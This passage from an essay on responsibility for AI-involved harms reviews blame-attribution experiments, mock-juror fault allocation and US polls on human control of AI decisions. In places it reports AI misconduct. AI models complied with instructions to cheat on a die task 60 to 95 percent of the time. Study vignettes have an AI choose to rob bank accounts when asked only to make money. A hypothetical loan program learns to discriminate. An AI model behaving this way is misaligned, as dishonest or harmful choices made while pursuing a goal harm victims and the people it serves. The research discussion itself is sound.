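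The deputy in this game had a real choice. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl 2013) gave the intermediary only two unfair outcomes to choose from. Leaders who used such an intermediary still lost less than those who chose directly, and the intermediary lost more than when the leader chose. This is a laboratory version of the moral crumple zone. A loan officer who can choose only the wording of a refusal could take the blame for the refusal.

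Blame doesn't always shift to someone else, however. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame*, when a spokesperson announced an unfair split that someone else had chosen, receivers punished both people more often and more heavily. Having a call centre deliver the bad news may therefore not protect the bank.

### When a person and a machine both make mistakes

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) had participants read about a car, driven jointly by a person and a machine, that killed a pedestrian. Participants then rated each driver's blame and causal role from 0 to 100. When only one driver had made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, whether human or machine. When one driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the other failed to step in, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

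In the first study, with 786 participants, the human scored about 17 points higher than the machine when both had erred. The machine also scored lower with a human partner than with a second machine, although it had done the same thing. As the main driver, for example, it scored 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup.

The gap was much smaller in the study that best represents the public. When 2,000 Americans, chosen to match the population, read a realistic news story about such a crash, the human scored only 2.6 points higher. The human scored higher in 33 of the 40 demographic groups. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would let carmakers off too lightly in such cases. The Miami jury in the Tesla case blamed the driver more but still ordered Tesla to pay heavy damages. Jurors hear weeks of evidence about the design, which a short news story leaves out.

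People also blame themselves more when they work with an AI than when they work with another person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants about two-member teams that process bank loans. In one, participants imagined that their team had discriminated against applicants, with no indication of which member was at fault. They gave themselves 48 points of responsibility out of 100 if their teammate was an AI, and 41 if it was a person. That effect is small, 0.24 on the scale that Vaccaro and colleagues used. In the other three studies the gap was 9 to 14 points, or 0.40 to 0.71, and it appeared whether people judged themselves or somebody else.

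Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy, since participants thought the AI had less freedom to act differently. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings, but all four studies found effects in the same direction. A bank's investigators should therefore be careful with a loan officer who says a wrong refusal was her fault, because she may believe it even if she had no way to see the error.

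### Users, developers and the AI itself

People blame an AI more than its user if the AI picks the harmful method. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States. In each, an AI and a person contributed to a theft from hundreds of bank accounts. If the user had only asked the AI to make money quickly, participants rated the AI's blame at 74 out of 100 and the user's at 50. If the user had told it to break into the accounts, they rated the AI's blame at 47 and the user's at 87.

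Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI told a man to make money quickly and he decided to rob the bank. He scored 94 for blame and the AI scored 26. People therefore blame whoever chose the harmful method, but they blame a human more than a machine for that choice.

A further study, with 159 participants, also had them rate the company that developed the AI. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so the scores need not add up to 100.

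| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the theft, and the developer had released the AI knowing it could suggest such attacks | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The user asked only for money and left the AI unsupervised, and the developer had not tested it properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

In the case with the vague request, adding the developer to the story lowered the user's blame from 50 to 36 but left the AI's almost unchanged. This is partly reassuring about responsibility gaps, because people readily blame a human organisation even when a machine chose the method. But the stories stated exactly what the developer had done wrong, which outsiders seldom know before an inquiry or a court obtains the documents.

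Ratings of responsibility don't reliably predict what people will do. In an experiment in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025), participants could pay to punish people who had made selfish choices. They punished equally whether those people had received advice from an AI or a person, although they rated responsibility differently in the two cases.

### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

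A court can't make an AI pay, so any blame jurors would give it has to go to someone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied where that blame goes, using 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each read two cases of accidental harm, such as an AI tool deleting business data, and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI. About 36 percent gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it.

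Three jurors gave identical first answers in a case about a leaked manuscript, then moved the AI's 15 percent in different ways.

| Answer | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One juror moved the AI's share to the company | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| One raised everyone's share in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| One raised the victim's and user's shares and cut the company's | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

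In most American states, a victim's own share of the fault reduces her compensation. On a loss of $100,000, she would receive $90,000 from the juror who moved everything to the company and $75,000 from the one who raised her share to 25 percent, even though her conduct was the same in both cases.

Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 73 percent moved some of its share to the victim or the user. Counting all of these as mistakes assumes that the company should take the AI's whole share, as an employer does for an employee's wrong. If raising every share in proportion is also acceptable, 27 percent still moved too much to the victim or the user. California no longer lets defendants argue that an AI caused the harm by itself, but this result suggests that the ban doesn't settle where jurors will put the blame.

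Some rules deny a victim all compensation once her share of the fault reaches a set level. Jurors who learned of these rules rarely moved their answers across that threshold, and those who did gave other reasons. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making any careless deployer or user liable for the victim's full compensation, so that she could collect from whichever can pay. This would protect her when jurors shift blame to a user with no money, but not when they shift it to her. Instructing jurors to treat the AI's acts as the company's own might prevent them from shifting blame to her.

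### Vague instructions and dishonest results

If people can avoid blame by handing over a choice, they may also use a machine to get a dishonest result without asking for it outright. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a die-rolling task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants watched ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time paid 60 cents instead of the 35 cents for honest reporting. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program report for them and controlled it in one of three ways.

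| How the participant controlled the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95 percent |
| Wrote a rule for each roll, such as "if it shows 2, report 2" | About 75 percent |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program | About 50 percent |
| Turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15 percent |

These rates come from two studies, with 597 and 801 participants, that gave nearly the same results. Participants who wrote rules had to spell out the lie, while those who set the dial could cheat without specifying how. The scoring may explain part of the fall to 15 percent, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. But the main results held when Köbis and colleagues measured the size of the reported rolls instead.

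The researchers also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human assistant and for an AI model. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for AI. Human assistants who were told to cheat fully obeyed about 25 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the task, although refusing cost them money. The AI models obeyed about 60 to 95 percent of the time. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on the particular lie at the end of the user's instructions worked best at stopping the models from cheating.

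Delegating to machines doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when artificial agents played for them in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The die task also had no victim except the researchers, who funded the payments. In a second task, participants declared earnings for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. They asked AI models to declare 83 percent of the earnings, slightly less than the 85 percent they asked human assistants to declare.

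The important finding for accountability concerns the person who sets the goal. Suppose the head of lending tells the bank's software to "maximise profit on small loans", and it learns to refuse people from poorer streets. She never asked for that, and no employee had a chance to object. In the loan map, the row for what the score should optimise lists only a model card and a trial as evidence. It should also include the exact wording of the goal, the methods the bank ruled out, and the name of whoever wrote both. Using software has one advantage here, because a written goal leaves a record and a quiet word to a subordinate doesn't.

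### What Americans tell pollsters

In 2018, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in which people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. They disliked it even when the machine's decision turned out well. Limiting the machine to giving advice reduced the dislike, but it was hard to remove altogether. Participants thought that machines could neither fully think nor feel.

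Recent American polls show a similar reluctance. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adults, 47 percent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to give accurate information, and 23 percent trusted it to make ethical decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 34 percent would let AI assist with hiring but not make the final decision, and 26 percent would allow the same for parole. These two figures don't show how many would exclude AI completely.

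Weapons polls show how much depends on the wording. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI MC AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026) asked the same 2,200 or so people three questions:

- 75 percent agreed that decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI.
- 73 percent supported requiring a human operator's approval before an AI-powered system can kill.
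- 57 percent rejected the idea that AI weapons should ever decide on their own to take a life, and 29 percent accepted it.

The percentages who wanted human judgement and who would sometimes let weapons decide alone add up to more than 100, so some people gave both answers. The 75 percent comes from Rocco's press release for the group, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, and the group campaigns for limits on AI. The 73 percent is more informative and supports a stricter rule than the Pentagon's directive, although the question didn't mention missile defence, where there is no time for approval.

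In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79 percent of respondents said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48 percent opposed developing "AI-enabled weapons" and 39 percent supported it. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), opinions changed when the question supposed that another country was already working on them. Majority support for human control in peacetime may therefore not last through an arms race.

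All these polls surveyed Americans, so they provide little evidence about support for European or Canadian rules. They also show no steady trend. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024.

Some survey answers suggest that people want information and influence as well as a human decision-maker. In the Rutgers survey, 76 percent wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used* (June 2026) reports that many people want more say over AI in their healthcare. Having a human doctor does not guarantee a patient either information or influence.

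### The public's list and the five criteria

The five criteria drawn from the moral arguments agree with the public on some decisions but not on others.

| Decision | Public view | What the criteria suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Killing in war | 73 percent want an operator's approval | Reserve planned strikes, and for missile defence reserve the order to switch the system on |
| Parole | 26 percent would let AI assist without the final call | Reserve it, since nobody can give back lost years and the prisoner has a claim to someone who answers |
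| Hiring | 34 percent would let AI assist without the final call | A quick human review on request may be enough, because a job can often be replaced or its loss compensated |
| Driving a taxi | Less comfortable than with impersonal tasks | Let people set the limits, and let the software drive if it crashes less |
| Detecting financial crime | 70 percent say AI should help | Let software flag cases, but have a person check before anyone is accused |

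The taxi result comes from CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, which found people more comfortable with AI doing tasks that affect them less directly. Discomfort with automated taxis is understandable, but if the taxis kill fewer people than human drivers do, a rule based on that discomfort will lead to more deaths.

The figure on financial crime in Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) shows the opposite risk. Respondents probably pictured software catching money launderers, and "detecting" sounds like help with an investigation. In Michigan's unemployment system, the software's detection also counted as the verdict, and it was usually wrong.

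Public opinion matters most for the criteria on values and answerability. If most defendants would not accept a sentence set by a program, courts have a reason to leave sentencing to judges, because a court needs people to accept its rulings. Polls can also help a bank or a minister predict which decisions will cause an outcry. But they cannot show whether a loan officer was careless, or whether a doctor or a program would make fewer fatal mistakes.

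Pollsters could ask people to choose between a doctor and a program after telling them how many more patients would die if doctors kept the decision. The answers would show how many additional deaths people would accept to keep a human in charge. Pollsters can't learn this by asking about "meaningful human judgment".
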